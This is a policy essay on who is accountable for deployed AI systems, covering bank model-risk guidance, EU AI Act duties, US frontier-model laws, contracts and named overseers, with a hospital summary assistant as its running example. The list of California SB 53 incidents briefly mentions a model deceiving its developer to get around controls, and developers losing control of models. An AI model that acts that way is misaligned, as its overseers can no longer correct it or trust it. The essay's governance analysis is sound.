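American bank supervisors have dealt with deployer responsibility longer than most regulators, because banks were buying statistical models long before they bought language models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) on model risk, the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017.

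Under SR 11-7, a bank that bought a credit-scoring model couldn't leave the model's accuracy to the vendor. Supervisors expected the bank to apply the same principles as it would to its own models. It had to get evidence from the vendor about how the model was designed and tested, validate its own use of the model, and compare the model's predictions with what happened to the bank's own borrowers. Supervisors recognized that vendors kept some of the workings secret, and they told banks to expect vendors to monitor their products and share the results. The bank still had to answer to supervisors for all of the monitoring, including the vendor's share.

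On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance with a new text, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

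Banks are still responsible for the models they buy, where those models remain in scope. iason, a consultancy, reads the new guidance as leaving banks accountable for validating and monitoring vendor models even though they can see little of the proprietary parts. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* adds that a bank can have an outside party do the validation and should document any customization. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, lists simpler expectations for validating vendor models among the main changes. IBM compares the new guidance with the 2011 guidance and finds that both treat vendor models as fully subject to model risk management, but it describes the 2011 expectations as relatively high and often prescriptive.

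Suppose a bank buys a statistical model that scores loan applicants and a product that uses a language model to summarize each applicant's file for a loan officer. The language model's developer then updates it without the bank's knowledge, and the summaries start to omit past bankruptcies. SR 11-7 didn't mention language models, but a cautious bank could have applied its principles to both products. The newer guidance, SR 26-2, covers only the scoring model.

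The exclusion doesn't free the bank from responsibility. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the agencies warn that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still deal with the risks of generative AI, even though regulators have signaled that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. The bank in the example is therefore responsible for the summaries, but the April guidance doesn't describe what adequate checking would involve.

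The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request through December 2, though an agency could have issued one without an OCC bulletin.

By June, supervisors had also begun asking banks about AI during routine visits, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued that month that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

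On November 4, the OCC issued the framework that contains the example of the transaction program. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. One of its six pillars covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's board and senior managers may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, and monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

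But this framework is for examiners. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The table compares the three documents.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 (April 2026) | OCC framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Banks | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners |
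| Generative and agentic AI | No separate treatment | Excluded | Main subject |
| Vendor models | The bank validates and monitors its own use | The same, with simpler expectations | One of sixteen components |
| Force | Often prescriptive expectations | No criticism for departing from it | No expectations for banks |

US supervision makes clear which organization must answer for a bank's AI, but lets the bank decide what the work is and who does it. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that the job of governing AI agents falls to every existing function in the bank, from procurement and legal to internal audit. It asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent without making a phone call first. With that many departments involved, the problem of many hands can reappear inside the one organization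 that is supposed to be responsible. UK rules on model owners try to address this problem.

### How each side answers the other

Supporters of developer responsibility object that holding deployers responsible would make them answer for things they can neither know about nor change. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. The bank with the faulty loan summaries did not know about the update and could not control it.

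Making the deployer responsible for everything could also discourage it from looking for faults. Reed and colleagues warn that close monitoring produces evidence against the firm, which could plausibly claim ignorance if it monitored little. A bank that finds bias through checks its financial regulator requires may discover that it has also broken data protection law and AI law. A regulator can counter this by punishing the failure to check as severely as the fault itself, but it must then specify the checks it expects, which the US agencies have avoided doing for generative AI.

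Those who hold the deployer responsible have a good reply to the first objection. A bank can decline a product it can't check, and deployers can check more than it seems. In the example of the doubled omission rate, a hospital that checked about 900 summaries instead of 100 would have roughly an 80% chance of spotting the change, with less than a 5% risk of a false alarm. Running Lin and colleagues' omission detector on 900 summaries would cost under $120. A detector that misses some omissions would need a larger sample, and staff would have to confirm its findings, but a large hospital could afford this. But a small clinic might take a year to produce 900 summaries.

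Deployers that are held responsible can also put pressure on their suppliers. The FCA requires British financial firms to make sure that IT contractors disclose developments that could seriously affect their service, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to data and premises. These rules made only the financial firms responsible, but Reed and colleagues report that they encouraged suppliers to offer those firms special terms.

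This worked because a whole industry had to ask for the same terms, but a single hospital has little bargaining power, and any customer can only demand information that it knows to ask for. Reed and colleagues also expect providers to resist making promises about AI agents, because unwanted actions are hard to predict.

American banks have responded by asking supervisors to deal with vendors directly. The OCC already examines certain services that outside companies provide to banks, partly under the Bank Service Company Act, according to its *2026 Cybersecurity Report* (2026). In May, bank trade groups described that law as a tool for vendor accountability in the *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). The ABA Banking Journal reports that the bankers' association wants regulators to examine more outside providers, though the association's main concern was the companies that run banks' core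 systems. Such examinations could reveal things that no bank can see for itself, but they wouldn't help a hospital that uses the same model.

Supporters of deployer responsibility object that a developer doesn't know what its customers are doing, and that finding out would have drawbacks. To notice allergies missing from summaries, the AI company would have to study patients' notes and summaries at every hospital that uses its model. Many hospitals would refuse, with good reason, because the records are confidential. A deployer that believed the developer was watching might also check less itself.

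They can also question whether one repair protects everyone, since a change to the model reaches every customer and can harm them as well as help them. Suppose hospitals complain that summaries leave too much out, and the developer adjusts the model to include more. A firm that uses the same model to write short alerts for emergency staff may now get alerts that are too long to read in time. The developer has to weigh one customer's problem against another's, often without knowing the second customer exists.

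Those who would hold the developer responsible can reply that it can help a great deal without patient records. It can compare each new version with the old one on a wide range of tests and publish the cases that got worse. It can announce updates in advance and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. When one customer reports a fault, it can warn the others. The developer knows the model well enough to do all of this without knowing the wards.

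This reply is convincing, but it gives up part of the original claim. A developer that does all these things is responsible for the model, but someone else still has to be responsible for its use in the hospital. Those who hold the deployer responsible make a similar concession when they say that banks should demand information from vendors, because the vendors then have to supply it. Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible and hold the others to account according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, already give duties to both developers and deployers.

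### Who can see, and who can act

Much of the remaining dispute is factual. Both sides think it is unfair to hold an organization responsible for something it could neither discover nor change, but they disagree about which organization is in that position.

The two sides disagree first about who can see a failure. The developer side assumes that the important failures are rare and spread across many customers, so they show up only when someone pools the results. The deployer side assumes that they depend on local details, such as a new note-taking template or a nursing home that relies on the summary. Both kinds exist, so the answer depends on how common and how harmful each is. It also depends on whether developers receive the results they would need to pool, which IBM and Writer say they often don't, and whether ordinary hospitals and banks have the staff to check enough cases.

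The other disagreement is about who can act in time. A developer may be able to restore an old version within hours, unless it has retired that version or has other customers who depend on the new one. A hospital can switch off its assistant, but its managers may hesitate if doctors are no longer used to writing summaries themselves. Patients can blame whichever organization the law holds responsible, but their summaries will be no safer if that organization can't detect or prevent the missing allergies.

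## Dividing duties by role through law and contract

Supporters of developer responsibility and of deployer responsibility both leave some of the work to the other party. A different approach makes that division explicit, using laws or contracts to assign each organization the duties it has the knowledge and power to perform.

### The argument for matching duties to roles

BSA, a trade association for software companies, supports this approach in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. It agrees with Cobbe and colleagues that developers know how a model was made and deployers know how people use it. It adds that an integrator knows what it changed, but usually cannot directly see the model's training or what customers do with the product.

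BSA concludes that laws should match duties to roles. No company would then be responsible for things it can't control, and the company best placed to deal with a risk would protect customers from it. Privacy law already has different rules for the organization that decides why and how to use personal data and for a contractor that handles the data on its instructions.

BSA's members would benefit from a rule that bases their duties only on information they already have, and what a company knows depends partly on what it asks. A developer that never asks whether its customers work in medicine knows less about medical risks, so it might have fewer duties under BSA's principle.

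One remedy is to make sharing information a duty too. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (NTIA, 2024), from a US government agency, recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers tell developers about their refinements and the system's actual effects.

### What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role in detail, using its own terms. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The health-software firm is the provider of the hospital's discharge-summary assistant, and the hospital is the "deployer". The AI company is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, which brings a separate set of duties.

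The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it throughout its lifetime. Under Article 72, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, the provider must collect and analyze performance data "actively and systematically", check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, analyze how it interacts with other AI systems. It also needs a written plan for this monitoring. Deployers may supply the data, so the software firm would depend partly on what the hospital sends.

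The provider must also report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to health that the system directly or indirectly caused. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines as 10 days for a death, 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days otherwise.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the assistant could be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the software firm and the authorities and stop using the assistant. After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately tell the firm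 first and then the authorities. If it can't reach the firm, the provider's reporting rules apply to the hospital instead.

The provider writes the instructions, so it can shift work to the deployer. If the software firm instructs doctors to compare every summary with the full record, it can blame the hospital for any allergy that a doctor misses. But a doctor who has to read the full record saves little time by using the assistant.

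A downstream company can also become the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. The new purpose makes the company a provider, even if it hasn't altered the underlying model. The outcome is less clear when a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff and some human resources staff use it to compare candidates. Schnurr wrote the paper for a research series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

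The original provider then has no further provider duties for that system, but it must help the new provider. It has to share technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing.

The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new product that needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version and significantly changes the product's accuracy. Whether this is substantial depends on which changes the vendor anticipated in its original assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. If the software firm's first assessment covered moving to newer versions of the model,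 the update that dropped the allergies might not need a new one, as long as performance stayed within the limits the firm had set.

The AI company's main duty to companies that build on its model is to keep the model's documentation up to date and available to them. According to the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), these companies need to understand the model well enough to integrate it and meet their own obligations. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A code of practice covers how these developers allocate responsibility internally.

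Fine-tuning creates a gap in these rules. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is large, and its guidelines suggest a threshold of roughly a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. A software firm that fine-tunes a frontier model on hospital notes will fall far below the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for smaller changes. Possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation to describe them.

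### Which EU duties apply now

Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amendment adopted in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for supervision and assessment. By October, only one of the standards had come out, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

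| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep model documentation up to date | Developer of a general-purpose model | Since August 2025. The Commission can impose fines since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Monitor the system and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Provider of a high-risk system | Formally since August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
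| Share information along the chain (Article 25) | Providers and their suppliers | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Monitor use, report, suspend and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |

The provider's monitoring duty is in Chapter IX of the Act, which has applied since August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed parts of Chapter III, including the rules that define those systems. The amendment also replaced a binding template for monitoring plans, due in February 2026, with guidance due by September 2027.

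The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private hospital that buys a high-risk assistant in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without these duties, while a public hospital might have to meet them by 2030.

### US state laws on frontier developers

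California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and all of them put the duties on the developer.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list the events that count:

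- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

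Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws would do little about the missing allergies. If a patient died because a summary left out a penicillin allergy, the death could be a serious incident under the EU's definition, but it would not normally be a critical safety incident in California or New York. California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

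The state laws also place no corresponding duties on integrators and deployers. A developer must report an incident, but its customers don't have to tell it that one has happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If nobody has to pass such reports to the developer, the developer may have nothing to send to the state.

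### What contracts can add

Companies can use contracts to assign work that the law leaves open. For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 25 will require the provider and each supplier of a model, tool or service in the system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

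The contract behind the hospital's assistant could deal with several matters.

Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a model. A developer might forbid its use for medical decisions, or allow it only if a doctor reviews every output. Such a rule can prevent harm, but it can also reduce the developer's own obligations. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider doesn't have to help a customer turn its system into a high-risk one if it has clearly specified that nobody should do so. A customer that goes ahead anyway takes on the provider's duties without a right to that help.

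An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. If a patient sues the hospital, for example, the software firm might have to reimburse the hospital. The indemnity determines which company bears the cost, while product liability law governs some of what the patient can claim. It may encourage the software firm to be careful, but it doesn't assign the task of checking for allergies.

A clause on incident notice can require the software firm to tell every customer within two days when one hospital reports a pattern of omissions. The clause needs to define an incident broadly enough to include errors that a doctor caught in time, so that customers are warned before a patient is injured. Customers can have reporting duties too. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) suggests that model developers consider licence terms that require customers who modify a model to report on its performance.

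Finding the cause depends on access to the logs. The hospital has the finished summaries, but the software firm or the cloud company may have the exact text that went into the model. If the cloud company deletes that text after 30 days and the hospital discovers the fault after seven weeks, no one can check whether the allergy was in the input. The EU's six-month rule for deployers wouldn't help, because it covers only logs that the hospital controls. A contract could require the other companies to keep their logs for six months too, although storing patient data longer creates privacy risks.

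Notice of version changes gives the hospital time to test, but that time can shrink as the notice passes through each company. If the developer gives the cloud company 30 days' notice, the cloud company promises the software firm 14 days, and the software firm promises the hospital three, every company could keep its promise and still leave the hospital only three days to run a few hundred old cases. The hospital would do better to demand that the software firm forward any notice within a day of receiving it, and that the old version stay available until the hospital has finished testing.

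A contract binds only the companies that sign it. In a companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) describes a high-risk product built on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. The product's maker deals with Microsoft, which may lack full information about the model. AI agents make this harder because they can call an outside web service while running. The company behind that service may have signed no contract and may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system.

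### How divided duties have worked in hiring

Regulators have more experience with AI in hiring, where one employer may combine tools from several vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research on these tools and compares laws in the EU, Colorado and New York City.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Vendors have no duties under the law and can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, and employers can't inspect the vendors' algorithms themselves. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found the required reports from only 5% of employers, though some of the others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software. An analysis of 116 audits that employers did file found missing demographic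 data and opaque methods.

Giving vendors a separate duty to test their own tools would not be enough either. A program that reads résumés may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a ranking program and a cut-off score.

The four-fifths rule in US employment law illustrates how this can happen. Under the rule, a selection process has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose a résumé reader passes women at 88% of the rate for men, and a ranking program then selects women from those who pass at 88% of the rate for men. Each vendor can show that its tool meets the rule, but the combined ratio is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%, so the whole process fails.

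Sharma and Molamohammadi propose dividing the work differently. Vendors would disclose how they approach fairness, auditors would test the assembled system, monitoring would continue after the audit, and documentation would cover every link in the chain. The audit of the assembled system is the most useful part of this proposal because it could catch the 77%. But it requires vendors to cooperate, and they can refuse if the law puts duties only on the employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi also warn that even full cooperation wouldn't let any one party see enough to audit everything. Their paper reviews laws and earlier studies, so it identifies weaknesses in the rules but can't show that the proposed split would work better.

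### Which of the hospital's tasks nobody has to do

If the hospital is in the EU, its protection depends first on whether the assistant is high-risk. Drafting discharge summaries isn't on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so the assistant would be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. The 2026 amendment excludes components that serve only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The software firm could claim this exclusion by describing the assistant as a typing aid. A patient with an undisclosed allergy could reasonably object that a failure would be dangerous, but that matters only if the assistant is part of a regulated product.

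If the assistant is not high-risk, the Act doesn't require the hospital or the software firm to monitor its summaries. The table shows what would happen if it is high-risk and all the postponed rules apply. It also takes into account Article 20, which requires providers to correct systems that break the rules and to inform deployers.

| Task after launch | Who must do it | What could still go wrong |
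|---|---|---|
| Check summaries for missing allergies | Software firm and hospital | The instructions may not tell the hospital to look for omissions |
| Give notice before the model changes | No one, unless a contract requires it | The new version may arrive without warning |
| Check that the product still complies after the change | Software firm | It may not know that the model has changed |
| Find the cause of a serious incident | Software firm | Other companies may hold the logs |
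| Stop using a dangerous version | Hospital | It must notice the danger first |
| Correct the product and warn other hospitals | Software firm | Only the AI company can repair the model itself |
| Correct summaries already sent to other doctors | No one | Family doctors may keep relying on them |
| Retire the system and check what depends on it | No one | Other software may still use its output |

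"No one" here means that the AI Act doesn't assign the task to any particular party. Medical law and data protection law may still require the hospital to correct its patients' records. But advance notice of model changes, which would have prevented the most harm in the example, depends entirely on the contracts.

### Whether the gap reappears at each handover

Critics can object that dividing duties by role moves the original problem to the points where one party's duty ends and the next one's begins. Schnurr describes a surgical department where this could happen even if everyone follows the rules. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second uses the estimate to suggest doses of anesthetic, and a third uses the same estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. A fourth uses the third system's output to help manage beds and discharges.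 The systems come from different vendors, and each has passed its own assessment.

The first vendor then updates its system with data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned for such updates, so this one probably isn't a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something different, and the ward alarm, which no one has changed, may work less well because its maker tested it with the old scores. The Act requires providers to analyze interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the first vendor may not know which alarm the hospital uses, and the alarm's maker may not know about the update.

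Warnings can also get lost. In the discharge-summary example, a warning from the developer has to pass through the cloud company and the software firm to reach the hospital, which takes three handovers. If each handover succeeds 90% of the time, the warning has about a 73% chance of reaching the hospital (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Supporters of role-based division reply that duties can overlap. If the developer also had to warn registered hospitals directly, and this too worked 90% of the time, the hospital would miss the warning only if both routes failed. The probability of that is 0.27 × 0.1, so about 97% of warnings would arrive. This assumes that the two routes fail independently, but both would fail if, for example, the developer never noticed the fault.

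The AI Act already assigns some duties to more than one organization. The provider and the deployer both monitor a high-risk system, and the hospital must report a serious incident to the authorities as well as to the software firm. If one of them fails in its duties, the other may still inform the authorities.

But overlap could bring back the volunteer's dilemma, in which each party does less because it expects another to do the work. Penalizing each party for its own failure to monitor, even if someone else catches the fault, would prevent this. In the earlier version of the game, monitoring cost each party $20,000. If a party that doesn't monitor expects to lose more than $20,000 in fines, monitoring becomes its best choice whatever the others do. A fine of $400,000 would be enough if regulators caught more than one such party in 20. A joint duty, with no penalty as long as one party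 performs it, would leave the dilemma in place.

Overlap also costs money, and a small clinic may struggle to repeat checks that its software firm has already done. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if their duties are uncertain or excessive, which could keep useful tools out of medicine. It makes sense to reserve overlapping duties for failures that are dangerous and easy to miss, such as omitted allergies.

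Even well-designed overlapping duties don't settle disagreements. The software firm's tests may show that a new version is safer on average while the hospital's own sample shows more missing allergies. The hospital can stop using the assistant, but only if someone there has the authority to make that decision and enough information to make it in time.

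## Naming one accountable person for each deployment

A hospital is more likely to switch off a faulty AI assistant in time if everyone already knows who makes that decision. Thompson proposes choosing such people in advance and calls the approach prospective design responsibility. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from faults in how the organization works. The organization then designates overseers, who must watch for those faults and correct them or recommend corrections. If the overseers neglect this work and another disaster follows, people will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed.

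The overseers have to answer only for their own neglect, not for the whole disaster. Suppose the hospital names its deputy medical director as owner of the discharge-summary assistant, with a duty to have staff check a sample of summaries every week. A patient then dies because a summary left out an allergy. Dividing the blame among the AI company, the cloud company, the software firm, the hospital and the doctor who signed could take years. But an inquiry could find out within a day whether the deputy director had the samples checked and what happened to the results.

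Thompson calls for new offices with this specific task. He does not think adding a line to an existing manager's job description is enough, and he accepts the irony of treating the problem of many hands by adding more hands. Naming an owner also settles the volunteer's dilemma, because the parties no longer have to guess who will monitor. But the other parties may then stop monitoring altogether, so nobody will notice if the owner fails.

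### Independence and knowledge

Thompson derives two requirements for overseers from the excuses people offer. He wants overseers to be independent so that they can't say they acted under compulsion, and knowledgeable so that they can't plead ignorance.

It is hard to find both qualities in one person. Overseers need to know about patterns that have not yet caused harm, and people mostly learn about these by working in an organization for years and making friends there. Those friendships also make it harder to report bad news. At the hospital, the doctor who introduced the assistant probably knows best how it fails, but might be embarrassed to switch it off. An auditor from finance would not be embarrassed, but might not realize that one missing line about penicillin matters more than ten spelling mistakes.

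Thompson's account of the 2010 oil spill suggests a way around this. The same US agency was responsible for regulating and promoting offshore drilling, and its top officials were close to the companies they regulated. The government later split the agency. Thompson concludes that conflicting tasks should go to different bodies, and that some oversight should go to people with a different point of view, such as a citizens' advisory council. These bodies would need rules about which takes priority when they disagree. He is wary of a hierarchy of overseers, because someone would then have to oversee the one at the top.

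### Model owners and senior managers in British banks

British banks already divide oversight in a similar way. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects them to follow the model risk principles in its supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

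The PRA describes a model owner as the person accountable for a model's development, implementation and use, who also ensures that it performs as expected. The owner may have built the model or rely on its output, so owners are likely to know the model well but not be independent. Independent validators judge whether the model suits its purpose, and they should have no stake in whether the bank approves it. Large banks often have a separate model risk function, which can restrict a model's use if the bank has given it enough authority. One or more senior managers are responsible for the whole framework.

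The principles cover models from vendors. Their definition of a model includes qualitative inputs and outputs, so they appear to cover a language model that summarizes loan applications. The American guidance of April 2026 excludes such a model. If the summaries began to leave out past bankruptcies, the head of consumer lending, as the model's owner, might have to answer for failing to notice, and the chief risk officer for a framework that let the bank use the model without testing it.

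Senior managers have personal legal duties under the Senior Managers Regime, which the UK introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

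According to DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus*, the regulators believe the regime already provides accountability for AI. Larger firms must appoint senior managers who are personally accountable for particular functions, activities or business areas, including any AI systems used in them.

### Whether senior managers know what regulators expect

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and the level of assurance that regulators expect from them. The law firm HFW notes that the Committee can't impose legal obligations, and quotes its complaint that firms have "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply.

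David Geale, an executive director at the FCA, had told the Committee that senior managers should be able to show they understood and controlled the risks in their areas. He said this required no new type of senior manager. HCR Law, another law firm, asks how much understanding is enough. A senior manager might know what a tool does in general but not how its more complex features work.

The FCA published guidance on October 19, 2026, meeting the Committee's deadline. The guidance gives examples of good and poor practice in three areas, including governance and accountability, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws these examples from the regulator's supervision, contact with firms and testing programs. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports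 that the guidance also warns about relying too heavily on those providers. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the findings shed little light on what regulators expect.

On November 24, the FCA added expectations for AI agents. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that firms and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when the firms use agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is also meant for technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that some of their products may need FCA authorization. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

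The Senior Managers Regime may fit less well as AI systems do more by themselves. The Mills Review describes five roles that people can have:

- an operator uses AI as a tool
- a collaborator plans and acts together with it
- a consultant guides it while it compares options and makes recommendations
- an approver authorizes what it has prepared
- an observer watches it act within agreed limits

TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the review expects the regime to cope when people act as operators, collaborators or consultants. When they act as approvers or observers, according to the review, the regulator may be unable to identify who was actually responsible for an outcome. A doctor who signs AI-written drafts is an approver in this sense, although hospitals are outside the regime.

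The law firm TLT warns that saying a person is "in the loop" will not be enough. A firm has to specify what that person should do, what information they receive and when they can intervene. It also has to decide how to record objections and whom to tell about a problem.

### Owners at frontier developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies a similar idea to the developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining who is responsible for large-scale risks at every level of the organization. A committee of the board might oversee these risks, while executives such as the head of research or the head of product are responsible for managing them and assign parts of the work to managers. Someone outside the main business, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives, and internal or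 external auditors check the whole arrangement. The companies also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 gave more of the work to one person, the responsible scaling officer. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train and deploy models, reviewing major contracts with deployment partners, overseeing the resources for carrying out the policy, and receiving reports that the company had broken it. Jared Kaplan took over the post that month from Sam McCandlish, a fellow Anthropic founder.

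The code and the policy both deal with catastrophic risks from a model as a whole. Neither puts anyone at the developer in charge of a single deployment, and the officer's duties would not cover allergies missing from one hospital's summaries. A developer with thousands of customers could hardly appoint a separate owner for each, but it could name one person for all its hospital customers.

### Stanford's monitoring plans

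A deployer can use a monitoring plan to specify who does what. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan et al., 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses for traditional and generative AI. Each plan sets out what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person must do. The measurements cover system integrity (whether the software runs and whether changes in the surrounding technology have disrupted it), performance (whether its output stays accurate as medical practice changes) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients).

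The table shows what such a plan might look like for the hospital in the example. The measurements and limits are invented.

| Group | What the hospital measures | When | Who acts | What that person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of requests that produce no draft | Daily | IT manager on duty | Above 5%, tells doctors to write summaries themselves and calls the software firm |
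| Performance | Sampled summaries that omit a recorded allergy | Weekly and after every known update | Deputy medical director | After one omission, orders a larger sample. After two in a week, switches the assistant off |
| Impact | Time that doctors save, and complaints from family doctors | Every three months | Chief medical officer | If the benefit has disappeared, retires the assistant |

Setting the limits beforehand makes it easier to act. The deputy director doesn't have to persuade colleagues that two omissions are serious, because they agreed on this before anyone became attached to the assistant. Investigators can also later compare what the deputy director did with what the plan required.

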